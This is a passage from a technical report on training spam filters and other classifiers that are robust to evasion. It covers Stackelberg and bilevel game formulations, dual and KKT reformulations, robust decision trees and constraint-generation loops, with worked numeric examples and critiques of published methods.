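When words are either present or absent, a natural budget is the number of words the attacker can change, K. In 2006, Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis studied an attacker who deletes the K features whose loss hurts the classifier most. In the prize email, the words contribute 2.0, 1.2 and 0.8 to the score. If K is 2, the attacker deletes the first two, which lowers the score by 2.0 + 1.2 = 3.2, to 0.3.

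The defender's problem now has a maximum (the worst deletions) inside a minimum (the best weights), and a standard solver can't handle that directly. Globerson and Roweis's remedy, as Torkamani (2013), in *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, describes it, is to write the attacker's choice as a linear program and replace it with its dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. If uᵢ is the amount that word i contributes, the attacker's best total is

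min over z ≥ 0 of K·z + Σ max(0, uᵢ − z).

With K = 2, the prize email gives 4.0 at z = 0, 3.2 at z = 1 and 4.0 at z = 2, so the minimum is 3.2, as expected. The defender can now minimise over the weights and z together. With a squared penalty on the weights, the problem is a convex quadratic program.

The same formula covers added words if uᵢ is how much the score falls when word i is added or removed. Two changes to the prize email then lower its score by 2.0 + 1.8 = 3.8, to −0.3, as sorting did.

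A linear program lets the attacker make a fraction of a change. This gives him no advantage when all changes cost the same, because making K whole changes is already optimal, but it can help him when costs differ. In the earlier knapsack example, change a lowers the score by 2 at a cost of 1, and change b lowers it by 3 at a cost of 2. With a budget of 2, the real attacker does best by choosing b, which lowers the score by 3, but the linear program combines a with half of b and lowers it by 3.5. The defender then prepares for an attacker somewhat stronger than the real one.

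Torkamani extended the method to inputs that affect each other's labels, such as web pages that link to one another. The attacker can change up to a fixed number of yes-or-no attributes across all the pages, and the classifier labels the pages jointly. Torkamani proves that with two classes and non-negative weights, fractional changes again give the attacker no advantage, so the quadratic program finds the best weights exactly. In experiments on real and simulated data, the resulting classifier consistently beat both one that ignored the attacker and one that ignored the links.

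### An attacker with his own objective

In the Stackelberg prediction game that Brückner and Scheffer introduced in 2011, the attacker responds to the weights by solving

minimise ℓ_A(f(x′)) + γ·‖x′ − xA‖²,

where ℓ_A is low when the classifier gives him the label he wants, and γ sets the cost of moving. If the score is linear and ℓ_A is convex and smooth, his one best response is the only point where the slope is zero:

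ℓ_A′(f(x′))·w + 2γ·(x′ − xA) = 0.

The defender adds this equation as a constraint for every email the attacker controls and minimises over w and all the x′ together.

If the attacker's problem also has limits, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions replace the single equation. They give each limit a multiplier, which measures how strongly it holds the attacker back, and require the multiplier to be zero unless the attacker is at that limit. According to Zhu and Boedecker, the new problem is equivalent to the original when the attacker's problem is convex and meets a regularity condition. The either-or requirements on the multipliers violate assumptions that standard solvers rely on, so Zhu and Boedecker's software starts with a relaxed version of them and tightens it in stages. The combined problem generally isn't convex, because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown inputs, so the solver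 may stop at a local optimum.

The attacker's problem must be convex, because otherwise the slope can be zero at a response that he would never choose. This is a substantial restriction. It excludes the spammer of the trade-off model, whose gain, min(0, f(x′)), has a concave kink where the score is zero. That spammer sends his original email when evasion isn't worthwhile, whereas an attacker with a smooth convex loss makes at least a slight change whenever lowering the score benefits him, even if he can't get past the classifier.

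Brückner and Scheffer also restricted the features. According to *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, they assumed that a transformation such as principal component analysis had already turned the words into continuous numbers that the attacker could change without limit.

### The least-squares game

If both players measure success by squared error, the attacker's response has a simple formula. Let y be the true label and z the score the attacker wants, which for a spammer might be −1. The score is f(x) = w·x, without b. The attacker solves

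minimise (w·x′ − z)² + γ·‖x′ − x‖².

Setting the slope to zero gives

x′ = x − ((w·x′ − z)/γ)·w,

so he moves in the direction of w or directly against it. Taking the product of both sides with w, and writing α for ‖w‖²/γ, gives his new score:

w·x′ = (w·x + α·z)/(1 + α).

This is a weighted average of the original score and his target. The input he sends is

x′ = x − ((w·x − z)/(γ + ‖w‖²))·w.

For example, take w = (1, 2), x = (1, 1), z = −1 and γ = 5. The original score is 3 and ‖w‖² is 5, so α = 1. The attacker moves from x to x − 0.4w = (0.6, 0.2), which scores 1, halfway between 3 and −1. The attacker's objective is 4 + 4 = 8. Staying at x or moving all the way to a score of −1 would each give 16.

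Substituting the new score into the defender's squared error leaves a problem in w alone:

minimise Σ ( (w·xᵢ + α·zᵢ)/(1 + α) − yᵢ )², with α = ‖w‖²/γ.

The fraction shows why large weights are dangerous in this game. Doubling w to (2, 4) raises the original score to 6, but it also raises α to 4, and the attacker lowers the score to 0.4 instead of 1.

The fraction also makes the problem non-convex. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe three ways around this in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*. In 2020, Bishop and colleagues used semidefinite programming, which optimises under the condition that a certain matrix never produces a negative quadratic expression. A later form of their program finds the largest lower bound on the defender's loss, which equals the minimum loss. In 2021, Wang and colleagues changed coordinates to replace the large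 matrix condition with many small ones, about one per feature. This gives a second-order cone program, which is easier to solve, but changing coordinates takes a long time when there are many features.

Wang and colleagues removed the fraction altogether in 2022. They replaced w and α with

w̃ = 2w/(√γ·(1 + α)) and α̃ = (α − 1)/(α + 1).

The attacked score then becomes a sum without a denominator:

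(√γ/2)·w̃·x + ((1 + α̃)/2)·z.

For every w, ‖w̃‖² + α̃² = 1, so the new unknowns lie on a sphere of radius 1. In the example, α̃ = 0 and w̃ = (0.45, 0.89), and the formula gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, as before. The defender now has an ordinary least-squares problem whose solution must lie on this sphere.

Wei and colleagues solve this version by keeping two copies of the unknowns, one free and one on the sphere. Each round has three steps:

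1. Update the free copy by solving a system of linear equations.
2. Update the other copy by rescaling a vector to length 1.
3. Adjust a correction term that pulls the two copies together.

The equations in the first step have the same matrix every time, so the program does the expensive part of solving them only once. These are some of their run times on artificial data, using a laptop:

| Data | Cone program | Earlier sphere solver | Wei and colleagues |
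|---|---|---|---|
| dense, 10,000 features, 5,000 examples | 27.2 s | 4.9 s | 12.5 s |
| dense, 10,000 features, 20,000 examples | 31.1 s | 16.1 s | 16.5 s |
| sparse, 30,000 features, 15,000 examples | 342 s | 1.3 s | 0.7 s |
| sparse, 30,000 features, 90,000 examples | 490 s | 2.8 s | 9.0 s |

Most of the improvement on sparse data comes from the sphere, which the earlier solver already used. The new method is faster than that solver in only one of these four cases. The sparse data also average only three non-zero features per example, far fewer than the number of different words in a typical email.

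Wei and colleagues argue that their method finds a global minimum because it converges to a point satisfying the KKT conditions, but those conditions alone don't guarantee a global minimum. For example, if the task is to find the point on a circle nearest to some point outside it, the farthest point on the circle also satisfies them. Their method did reach the minimum on three real datasets, about wine, buildings and insurance, where its loss differed from the cone program's by less than 0.01%.

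This game may not describe spam accurately. Squared error penalises a score for being too high as well as too low. If the true label in the example is +1, the attack reduces the defender's loss from 4 to 0, although it brings the email closer to passing. The sphere also requires the same α for every example, so honest senders move their emails too. If only spammers can move their emails, the honest emails keep the loss (w·x − y)², and the substitution no longer removes the denominator.

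### Attackers without a unique best response

The pessimistic models of Benfield and his co-authors do without convexity and uniqueness, and assume that the attacker breaks ties against the defender. Write L for the defender's loss, J for the attacker's objective and θ for whatever the attacker controls. The 2024 model, in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, looks for values that satisfy

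- ∇_w L = 0, so that small changes to the weights don't help the defender;
- ∇_θ L − μ·∇_θ J = 0 with μ ≥ 0, a condition for the most harmful of the attacker's best responses;
- ∇_θ J = 0, so that small changes don't help the attacker.

In this model, the attacker writes new spam instead of editing old spam. For each word, he controls two numbers that determine how often it appears. A steep S-shaped curve replaces the jump between absent and present. With 1,000 words, there are 5,000 equations and 3,001 unknowns. The Levenberg–Marquardt method repeatedly approximates the equations with linear ones and takes a limited step that reduces the sum of squared errors. It can stop at any point that satisfies the equations, even if that point does not solve the game.

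The experiments used the earliest 2,000 emails from a 1993–2007 collection for training and later years for testing. Up to 2001, the model did no better than ordinary logistic regression and generally did worse. The model outperformed logistic regression in later years, when spam had changed more. It worked best when the attacker's invented emails made up 5% or 7.5% of the spam in the training data, and 25% was the worst setting in every year but one. From 2003 on, at least one setting beat Brückner and Scheffer's model each year, but this comparison favours the new model because a defender has to choose a setting before seeing future mail.

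The 2024 paper also reports that the results depended heavily on the attacker's starting point, and that the most reliable choice was to copy word frequencies from existing emails. This suggests that the solver's path affects the results as much as the game does. The model allows the attacker to use every word with a negative weight and no word with a positive one. However, the S-shaped curve starts out so steep that it is almost flat outside a very narrow range, so the solver often does little to move the attacker away from realistic emails.

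Benfield and colleagues added the minimum cosine similarity in 2025. Each limit brings a condition that two numbers, a and b, are non-negative and at least one is zero. They replace this condition with an equivalent equation, √(a² + b²) − a − b = 0, and solve the larger system in the same way. They expect to find only stationary points, where no small change helps.

Over 100 random starting points, the classifiers varied much less than those from the unconstrained model. This may be partly because the attacker had little influence. In this comparison he could alter two emails and had to keep a similarity of at least 0.999, and stricter limits kept the classifier closer to an ordinary one. The model beat ordinary logistic regression in every test year on both spam and fake reviews, but its best setting was chosen separately for each year, which again gave it the benefit of hindsight.

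The similarity limit leaves the attacker free to change a vector's length. If a permitted direction has a negative score, he can lower the score indefinitely by going further in that direction. If every permitted direction has a positive score, he can approach zero by shrinking the vector but never reach it. Except in borderline cases, he therefore has no best response. A limit on length would fix this. Ties also matter less than one might expect from a model called "pessimistic". With w = (1, 2), for example, the inputs (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) both score 1, so the defender loses the same amount whichever one the attacker sends.

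Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, applied the constrained model to predicting wine quality and house prices, where sellers might misreport details to get a higher valuation. The error under simulated attack was lowest when the modelled attacker controlled only one wine or two houses in the training data, and rose to about the level of ordinary regression as the attacker controlled more. But the simulated sellers responded to an initial set of weights rather than the model being tested, so the results don't show how accurate that model would be once sellers knew it.

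This version keeps the original meaning of the features, which lets the defender see which ones the attacker changed. The paper interprets a small change, such as the one in chlorides, as a sign that the feature is easy to exploit. But the least-squares formula suggests that the feature may hardly affect the prediction, because in that formula the attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight.

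### Optimally robust decision trees

With a single decision tree, the defender can replace the search for the worst attack with an exact check of the leaves the attacker can reach. This works because the tree's prediction depends only on which leaf the input reaches, and a tree has few leaves. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2022) counts an example as an error if any permitted change can take it to a leaf with the wrong label.

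Suppose honest emails have 0 and 3 links, spam emails have 4 and 6, and any sender may add or remove one link. A tree that flags emails with more than 3 links classifies all the original emails correctly but makes two errors under attack, because the 4-link spam can drop to 3 links and the 3-link honest email can rise to 4. A tree that flags emails with more than 4 links makes only one error, which is missing the 4-link spam.

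Vos and Verwer use a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) to find the best tree. Its variables represent the feature and threshold for each question and the label for each leaf. For every example and question, two more variables record whether a permitted change can send the example left and whether one can send it right, and both can be 1. The constraints set an example's error variable to 1 if the example can reach a leaf with the wrong label, and the solver minimises the number of errors.

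They also calculate a minimum number of errors for any classifier under attack. The 3-link honest email and the 4-link spam can both have 3 links after an attack, so no classifier can be right about both. If k separate pairs of examples conflict in this way, any classifier makes at least k errors. In the example, k is 1, so the second tree is optimal.

On eight datasets with between 277 and 6,497 examples, and 30 minutes for training, ordinary trees averaged 38.8% accuracy under attack. GROOT, a fast method that builds a robust tree one question at a time, averaged 72.6%. The MILP averaged 72.0% on its own and 73.5% when it started from GROOT's tree. That 0.9-point gain over GROOT is smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the MILP is mainly useful here as evidence that GROOT is already close to optimal. Some of the accuracies also mean little. On the diabetes data,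 all the robust methods in the detailed comparison scored 64.9% at every attack strength, about what a tree would get by always predicting the more common class.

The program roughly doubles in size with each extra level of the tree. For most datasets, the solver could prove it had found the best tree only up to a depth of two, which means at most three questions in the tree.

### When the substitution is worth making

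The defender has good reason to solve the game as a single optimisation problem when the filter is linear and the worst-case attacker has a distance budget or a fixed number of word changes. Training is then a convex problem with a global optimum, and the formula is exact, so it covers attacks that an approximate routine would miss. The same guarantee holds for small decision trees if the solver finishes.

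Other attackers are harder to fit into a single optimisation problem. If a spammer gives up when evasion takes too much effort, the defender's loss has a jump that no convex formula can reproduce. For an ensemble of trees, finding even one successful attack is NP-complete, so the defender can't expect a compact formula for the worst one. Changing the model of the attacker to fit the mathematics also introduces errors. For example, the model makes the attacker too strong if it allows words to be partly present, and too weak if it forbids adding words.

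With a linear score, the defender's problem remains convex even when some changes to an email use more of the attacker's budget than others. The worst-case loss on an email is the maximum of many convex functions, one for each attack the budget allows, and the maximum of convex functions is also convex. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum. However, there may be far too many attacks to list.

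## Adding attacks one at a time: constraint generation

A spammer who can change up to ten of 50 words has about 13 billion possible versions of each email. To guard against all of them, the defender would have to give the solver a separate constraint for each. Most of these constraints make no difference to the answer. If a linear program has n unknowns and a solution, some set of at most n constraints is enough to determine its lowest value. The defender doesn't know in advance which constraints those are, but can use the attack routine to look for them.

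Constraint generation means solving a problem with few of its constraints, finding one that the solution violates, adding it and solving again. To train a classifier this way, the defender keeps a working set of attacks, T, which may at first contain only the original spam, and repeats three steps:

1. Train the classifier against the attacks in T.
2. Use the attack routine to find the attacker's best response to that classifier.
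3. If the response isn't in T yet, add it and go back to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

### A filter with three words

Suppose a filter checks only for the words "prize", "click" and "meeting", listed in that order in each email's vector, and b is −1. The spammer's original email contains the first two words, so it is (1, 1, 0). There are two honest emails, (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The spammer can make one change, and he makes whichever one lowers his score most.

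The defender wants the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values that put every email's score on the correct side of zero by at least 1. Because b is −1, the weights of the words in each spam email must add up to at least 2, and those in each honest email to at most 0.

| Round | New in T | Weights | Sum of absolute weights | Spammer's best response | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | (0, 1, 0) | −1 |
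| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | 4 | (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) | 1 |

In the first round, all the weight is on "prize", so the spammer deletes that word. In the second, the weight moves to "click", so he deletes that word instead. In the third, both words have a weight of 2, and either one is enough to flag the email. Both of his best responses are already in T, so the loop stops.

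The spammer could have sent four different emails, and T contains three of them. The fourth, (1, 1, 1), adds "meeting". The defender never had to consider it, because "meeting" has a weight of 0, so adding it doesn't help the spammer.

If the spammer can make two changes, he can delete both words and send (0, 0, 0), which is identical to an honest email. The same input would then need a score of at least 1 and at most −1, so no weights satisfy the constraints. A defender who uses the hinge loss instead of strict constraints gets only a useless answer. An email without any of the three words always scores −1, so the spammer can cause a loss of 2 whatever the weights are. Setting every weight to zero minimizes the loss, but the filter then delivers every email. When this happens, the defender should check whether the model allows the attacker to make changes that would ruin his message.

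### Why stopping means the filter is optimal

In the worst-case game, the loop finds the best possible filter if the attack routine is exact. Let L_A(w) be the adversarial loss when the attacker can use any permitted attack, and L_T(w) the loss when he can use only the attacks in T. He picks whatever hurts the defender most, so taking options away from him can't increase the loss:

L_T(w) ≤ L_A(w) for every w.

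Let w_T be the weights that minimise L_T, and w* the weights that minimise L_A. Then

L_T(w_T) ≤ L_T(w*) ≤ L_A(w*) ≤ L_A(w_T).

The first inequality holds because w_T minimises L_T, the second because the loss over a smaller set of attacks cannot be higher, and the third because w* minimises L_A. When the loop stops, T already contains a worst attack for every spam email, so L_T(w_T) = L_A(w_T). These are the two ends of the chain, so all the terms between them are equal too, and w_T has the lowest adversarial loss of any filter. If there are finitely many attacks, the loop must stop, because every round but the last adds at least one new attack.

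The chain is useful even before the loop finishes. Suppose training against T gives a loss of 40, and the attack routine raises it to 43. No filter can have a loss below 40, so the defender could stop there, knowing that the filter's loss is within 3 of the best possible.

The last step of the argument fails if the routine misses an attack. In the three-word example, suppose the routine overlooks (1, 0, 0) in the second round. The loop then stops with weights of (0, 2, 0) and an apparent loss of zero, but a spammer who deletes "click" gets through with a score of −1 and a hinge loss of 2. L_T(w_T) is still a correct lower bound, because the spammer could make every attack in T, but the defender can no longer conclude that the filter achieves it.

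If an approximate routine always finds an attack on each email whose loss is within ε of the largest possible, and there are n spam emails, the final filter's loss is at most nε above the minimum. Any attack that the current filter handles worse than those in T is worth adding, so the defender can use a fast approximate routine until it finds no more such attacks, and needs an exact one only for the final check.

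### Cutting-plane training

Optimisation researchers call this a cutting-plane method, because each new constraint cuts away some of the remaining solutions. In *Convex Learning with Invariances* (2007), Teo, Globerson and colleagues used an early version for classifiers to train them on inputs that someone might alter without changing their true label. Their examples include rotating a handwritten digit slightly and respelling "Viagra" as "V1agra".

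With two labels, their loss on an input x with label y amounts to

max over s of max(0, Δ(s) − y·f(s(x))).

Here s is a permitted transformation, and Δ(s) is the penalty for a mistake on the transformed input. If Δ(s) is always 1, this is the worst-case hinge loss. Δ(s) can be smaller for extreme transformations, such as overexposing an image until nobody could read it. With a linear score, the loss is convex for any set of transformations, so the defender needs only a procedure that finds the worst transformation.

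Their algorithm keeps a separate working set for each training example. It goes through the examples in turn and finds the worst transformation of each. If that transformation's loss exceeds the largest loss in the example's working set by more than a tolerance ε, the algorithm adds it to the set and trains again. It stops when a full pass adds nothing. Teo and colleagues show that the time needed grows at most in proportion to 1/ε², and say the bound can be improved to 1/ε. This holds even with infinitely many transformations, so the number of rounds need not grow with the number of attacks.

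They used handwritten digits to test how many transformations matter, with 20 possible shifts, rotations and other distortions and between 10 and 50 training images per digit. They trained one classifier with the loop and another on every distorted image from the start. Both were much more accurate than a classifier that ignored the distortions. The classifier trained with the loop depended on about half as many support vectors, the training examples that determine where the boundary lies.

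In the spam experiments, the attacker could multiply the counts of up to K words by any factor between a lower and an upper limit. Sorting was enough to find the best changes, so each round was fast enough for 4,000 training emails with 206,908 features. The ordinary hinge loss gave an average accuracy of 74.75% on 7,500 test emails. Training against an attacker who could delete up to 14 words gave 81.73%, and training against one who could multiply the counts of up to ten words by factors from 0.5 to 8 gave 83.71%.

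These were existing emails rather than best responses to the new filters. The improvement shows that worst-case training can help when later mail differs from the training mail, but it is little evidence that the training helps against a spammer who studies the filter. The scaling attacker is also more limited than real spammers because he can only multiply word counts. He can repeat "meeting" if it's already in his email, but he can't add it if it isn't, since multiplying a count of zero leaves it at zero.

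A year earlier, Globerson and Roweis had built the word-deletion attack into a single quadratic program. That program needs a variable for every feature of every training example, which comes to about 10 million for a standard collection of handwritten digits, according to Teo and colleagues. The constraint generation loop avoids creating most of these variables.

Later researchers applied the loop to other sets of changes. *Learning Data Manifolds with a Cutting Plane Method* (Chung, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) used it for objects whose appearance varies continuously, instead of sampling large numbers of examples. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Justin, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) used it for decision trees whose features are whole numbers or categories, such as survey answers.

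Justin and colleagues studied changes in how people answer questions rather than evasion, but they prepare for the worst case in the same way. They explain that the usual way to combine the inner and outer optimisations into a single problem, replacing the inner one with its dual, normally fails when the possible changes are discrete, because the dual no longer has the same optimal value. When they knew how the data would shift, their decision trees improved worst-case accuracy by up to 12.48% and average accuracy by up to 4.85% over an optimal tree that ignored the changes.

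### A program for attackers with their own aims

Teo and colleagues' loop works only if the attacker wants to maximise the defender's loss. Li and Vorobeychik wanted to train a linear filter against the spammer in their budget model, who instead makes the smallest change that gets his email past the filter. The defender's program must then compute which attack the spammer would choose for any given weights.

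They do this with a MILP. Let i number the attackers and a the attacks in T. Attack a has features x_aj and costs attacker i an amount c_ai. The constant Q_ai is 1 if that cost is within his budget and 0 if not. The program chooses the weights w_j and three sets of further variables:

- z_ai is 1 if attacker i selects attack a, and 0 otherwise.
- m_aij stands for the product z_ai·w_j.
- r_a is 1 if the filter lets attack a through, and 0 if the filter flags it.

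The objective is the adversarial loss from the start of this report, with the hinge loss and a penalty on the sum of absolute weights:

minimise Σ (benign k) max(0, 1 + w·x_k) + Σ (attackers i) max(0, 1 − e_i) + δ·Σ_j |w_j|,

where e_i is the score of whatever attacker i sends. As printed in Li and Vorobeychik's 2018 paper, the program treats positive scores as benign, although the paper defines them as malicious. The signs here follow the definition.

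The first constraint makes each attacker select exactly one attack:

Σ_a z_ai = 1.

The second calculates his score. If his selected attack is within budget, he sends it, and otherwise he sends his original xᵢ:

e_i = Σ_a Σ_j m_aij·( Q_ai·x_aj + (1 − Q_ai)·x_ij ).

A linear program can't multiply two variables, so a third group of constraints makes m_aij equal to the product without computing it:

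−M·z_ai ≤ m_aij ≤ M·z_ai,

w_j − M·(1 − z_ai) ≤ m_aij ≤ w_j + M·(1 − z_ai),

where M is a number larger than any weight. For example, take M = 10 and a weight of 2. If z_ai is 1, the second line forces m_aij to be 2. If z_ai is 0, the first line forces it to be 0.

The fourth constraint is meant to ensure that the selected attack is the attacker's best. For every attack a′ in T,

Σ_a z_ai·c_ai ≤ c_a′i + M·(1 − r_a′).

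If the filter lets a′ through, r_a′ is 1 and the attacker's selection may cost no more than a′. If the filter flags a′, the right-hand side is so large that the constraint has no effect. (M must also be larger than any cost.)

Finally, r_a has to match the filter's decision:

(2·r_a − 1)·w·x_a ≤ 0.

This requires the score to be at most zero if r_a is 1 and at least zero if r_a is 0. It contains products of r_a and the weights, which Li and Vorobeychik replace in the same way as before. In their trade-off model, where the attacker minimises his score plus his costs, the program doesn't need r_a, but it still has products involving the weights because the weights appear in the attacker's objective.

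The printed constraints require the selected attack to cost no more than any attack that passes, but they don't require the selected attack to pass. Suppose T contains the original prize email, at a cost of 0, and the disguise, at a cost of 2. When "meeting" has a weight of −1.8, the disguise passes, so the spammer should select it. But the original costs less, so it also meets the constraint. The solver minimises the defender's loss, so it selects the original and returns a loss of 0 on the spam, when the real loss is 1.3.

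Adding the constraint z_ai ≤ r_a would close the gap by restricting the attacker to attacks that pass the filter. He also needs an option to give up, with a cost just above his budget, because otherwise he would have nothing to select when a filter stops every attack in T. The omission may affect only the printed version, not the code used for the experiments.

### A hundred representative spammers

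The full program would need these variables for every spam email and every possible attack. Li and Vorobeychik use constraint generation to reduce the number of attacks, starting with a few random ones. In each round, they solve the MILP, run an attack routine for each attacker, and add the resulting attacks to a pool that all attackers share. For the budget model, the routine is a variant of the one Lowd and Meek designed for attackers who see only the filter's decisions.

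To reduce the number of attackers, they sort the spam into 100 clusters and replace each cluster with its average. In their 2014 experiments, Li and Vorobeychik found that 80 to 100 clusters gave nearly the lowest error they could achieve and saved a great deal of time. But these averages aren't real emails. If 60% of the emails in a cluster contain "prize", the average contains 0.6 of the word, and a guarantee about the average doesn't cover every spammer in the cluster.

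Even with both shortcuts, a program with 50 words, 100 attackers and 200 attacks in T has 20,000 selection variables and a million products. The constraints on the products are also loose. MILP solvers usually begin by allowing fractions, and if z_ai is ½ in the earlier example, m_aij can be anything from −3 to 5 even though the weight is 2. The constraints therefore do little to limit the attacked score until the solver has fixed many of the selections one by one. Li and Vorobeychik say the method handles only dozens of features, whereas their retraining method, a substitute that takes less computation, handles thousands.

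In 2014, they compared the MILP with an ordinary support vector machine and with two versions of Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg game, one with linear loss and one with logistic loss. They used Enron emails, Ling-Spam and a collection of internet advertisements. The simulated attacker had either a budget of 5 and five test messages or a budget of 20 and ten test messages. The MILP did significantly better than every alternative in every case they evaluated. Their simpler defence, which merges equivalent words into one feature, often beat both versions of the Stackelberg game on the Enron emails but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam.

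The 2018 paper also compared the MILP with a support vector machine whose penalty matched the attacker's cost measure, and the MILP again did significantly better. This comparison helps separate the effect of modelling the attacker from that of ordinary regularisation.

The tests also favour the MILP because the simulated attackers followed the same kind of model that it trained against, while Brückner and Scheffer's method assumes features that can take any value and an attacker with different aims. The results therefore show that a filter gains from a correct model of the attacker, but not how the MILP would compare with the same baselines if its own model were wrong.

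In the 2014 experiments, the MILP gave non-zero weights to more words as the attacker's number of test messages grew. The three-word filter likewise gained a non-zero weight when it went from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 0). The penalty on absolute weights favours filters that use few words, and the attacks in T counteract it where relying on few words would be dangerous.

### Stopping too early

Li and Vorobeychik call their solution locally optimal in their 2014 paper, but in their 2018 paper they call the approach exact and say it computes an optimal solution. The approximate attack routine and the clusters weaken this stronger claim, which can be false even without them.

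Suppose the defender has two classifiers, and the attacker has two attacks, a and b. The table gives the defender's losses.

| | Attack a | Attack b | Attacker prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 5 | 1 | b |
| Classifier 2 | 3 | 10 | a |

The attacker would answer classifier 1 with b and classifier 2 with a, so the defender should choose classifier 1 and lose 1. But if the loop starts with only a in T, classifier 1 appears to give a loss of 5 and classifier 2 a loss of 3, so the loop picks classifier 2. The attacker's best response to classifier 2 is a, which is already in T, so the loop stops with a loss of 3.

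The proof for the worst-case game required that a smaller T never overstate the loss, but here it does. When T contains only a, classifier 1 appears to have a loss of 5, because the attacker has to use an attack he would never choose. Since the loop never deploys classifier 1, the attack routine never returns b.

If the attacker only wanted to hurt the defender, the loop would find the correct answer for the same table. He would answer classifier 2 with b, for a loss of 10. The loop would then add b, switch to classifier 1 and stop there, with a loss of 5.

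These numbers can't arise in the budget model, because the cost of an attack doesn't depend on the classifier. If b had the lower cost and could get past both classifiers, the attacker would never switch to a. The example does fit the model if b has the lower cost and classifier 2 flags it, so that the loss in the bottom row is 0 instead of 10. The attacker still uses b against classifier 1 and a against classifier 2, and a loop that starts from a still stops at classifier 2.

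The example has only two classifiers, and a real filter can have a much wider range of weights, so we can't tell from it how often the loop stops too early in practice. But it shows that an unchanged T doesn't prove the filter is optimal when the attacker has his own aims. A defender who uses the loop anyway can run it from several starting sets, use the attack routine to calculate each resulting filter's true loss, and keep the one with the lowest loss.

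### Using T to limit the attacker's objective

The failure occurs because T restricts what the attacker can do. A better method lets him use any permitted attack and uses T only to rule out responses that are worse for him than something in T. If J(w, x′) is the attacker's objective, which he wants to make small, the defender solves

minimise L(w, x′) over the weights w and all permitted attacks x′

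subject to J(w, x′) ≤ J(w, t) for every t in T.

The solver chooses both the weights w and the attack x′ to favour the defender. The constraints rule out any x′ that is worse for the attacker than an attack already in T. After each solution, the attack routine calculates the attacker's true best response to w. If x′ is as good for the attacker as that response, the loop stops. Otherwise, the loop adds that response to T and solves again.

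With only a in T, the method now solves the counterexample correctly. Classifier 1 may be paired with either attack, since the attacker likes b at least as much as a, but classifier 2 may be paired only with a. The lowest loss among these pairs is 1, when classifier 1 is paired with b. The attack routine confirms that b is the best response to classifier 1, so the loop stops.

The prize game illustrates how an added attack works. The defender sets the weight of "meeting" to −1.8 or −1.4, and the profit-seeking spammer sends either his original email or the disguised version.

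1. T starts empty, so the solver picks the most convenient pair, a weight of −1.8 and the original email, with a loss of 0.
2. The attack routine finds that the spammer would prefer the disguise, which earns him 0.5 instead of nothing, and adds it to T.
3. At −1.8, only the disguise is now acceptable, with a loss of 1.3. At −1.4, the disguise would cost the spammer 2, so he can still send the original, with a loss of 0.3. The solver picks −1.4 and the original.
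4. The attack routine confirms that the original is his best response, and the loop stops.

The solver's answer is now optimal when the algorithm stops. The best filter and the attacker's response to it satisfy every constraint that T could contain, because a best response is at least as good for the attacker as any other attack. The solver's loss therefore can't be higher than the true optimum. Once the attack routine confirms that the chosen attack is a best response, the attacker could really send it, so the loss can't be lower than the optimum either.

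Researchers in bilevel programming know this approach well and call the attacker's best achievable objective, as a function of w, the value function. According to *Network Relaxations for Discrete Bilevel Optimization under Linear Interactions* (2024), leading methods first drop the requirement that the follower respond optimally and then approximate the value function step by step. *Bilevel Mixed-Integer Linear Program with Binary Tender* (2025) notes that dropping the requirement gives a lower bound on the leader's result. This bound can be far too optimistic. In a small example from *Network flow-based cuts for binary bilevel programs* (2026), it is −14, while the leader can achieve only −5.

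Li and Vorobeychik's MILP could be changed along these lines by giving each attacker one yes-or-no variable per word to describe the email he sends, instead of having him select an attack from T. Unless he gave up, that email would have to pass the filter and cost no more than any attack in T that also passes. With 50 words and 100 attackers, the program would have 5,000 products of weights and sent words instead of a million. The smaller program wouldn't necessarily be faster to solve, though, because the solver would have more attacks to choose from.

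The available general-purpose solvers don't fit the problem well. *A Value-Function-Based Exact Approach for the Bilevel Mixed-Integer Programming Problem* requires all of the leader's variables to be whole numbers. *A New General-Purpose Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Bilevel Linear Programs* allows continuous ones only if they don't appear in the follower's problem. A filter's weights are continuous, and they appear in the follower's problem because they determine which attacks pass.

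One workaround is to round the weights. A weight between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.1 has 101 possible values, which seven yes-or-no variables can represent. *A Dantzig–Wolfe Single-Level Reformulation for Mixed-Integer Linear Bilevel Optimization* (Lefebvre and Schmidt, 2025) avoids the value function by replacing the follower's discrete problem with an equivalent convex one, but the resulting single problem is nonlinear.

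Confirming a best response can also be slow. *Graph4BiLO* (2026) gives a case where each exact evaluation of the value function requires solving a knapsack problem, as it does for a spammer whose changes have different costs. Like *Improving Directions in Mixed Integer Bilevel Linear Optimization* (2025), the method also follows the optimistic convention, which assumes the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor. The defender should therefore test the final filter against the most harmful of the attacker's best responses.

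### Speed compared with a single problem

When the worst attack has a convenient formula, the defender can either put the formula into one training problem or use the loop. Both give the same filter in the worst-case game, so the choice depends on speed. Researchers have compared the two in robust optimisation, which plans for the worst values that uncertain data, such as prices or demand, could take. The mathematics is the same as in worst-case training, with the possible data values in place of the attacks.

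Which method is faster depends on the type of problem and on how the possible values are limited. Fischetti and Monaci (2012) limited how many values could change, much like a limit on changed words. They found that adding constraints as needed could be up to 100 times as fast as solving the single problem for linear programs, but had no such advantage for problems with whole-number variables. According to *Global and Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Quadratic Programs* (2025), a later comparison found the reverse when the possible values formed an ellipsoid, the counterpart of a limit on straight-line distance. Solving the single problem was faster for linear programs, while adding constraints as needed was faster for those with whole-number variables.

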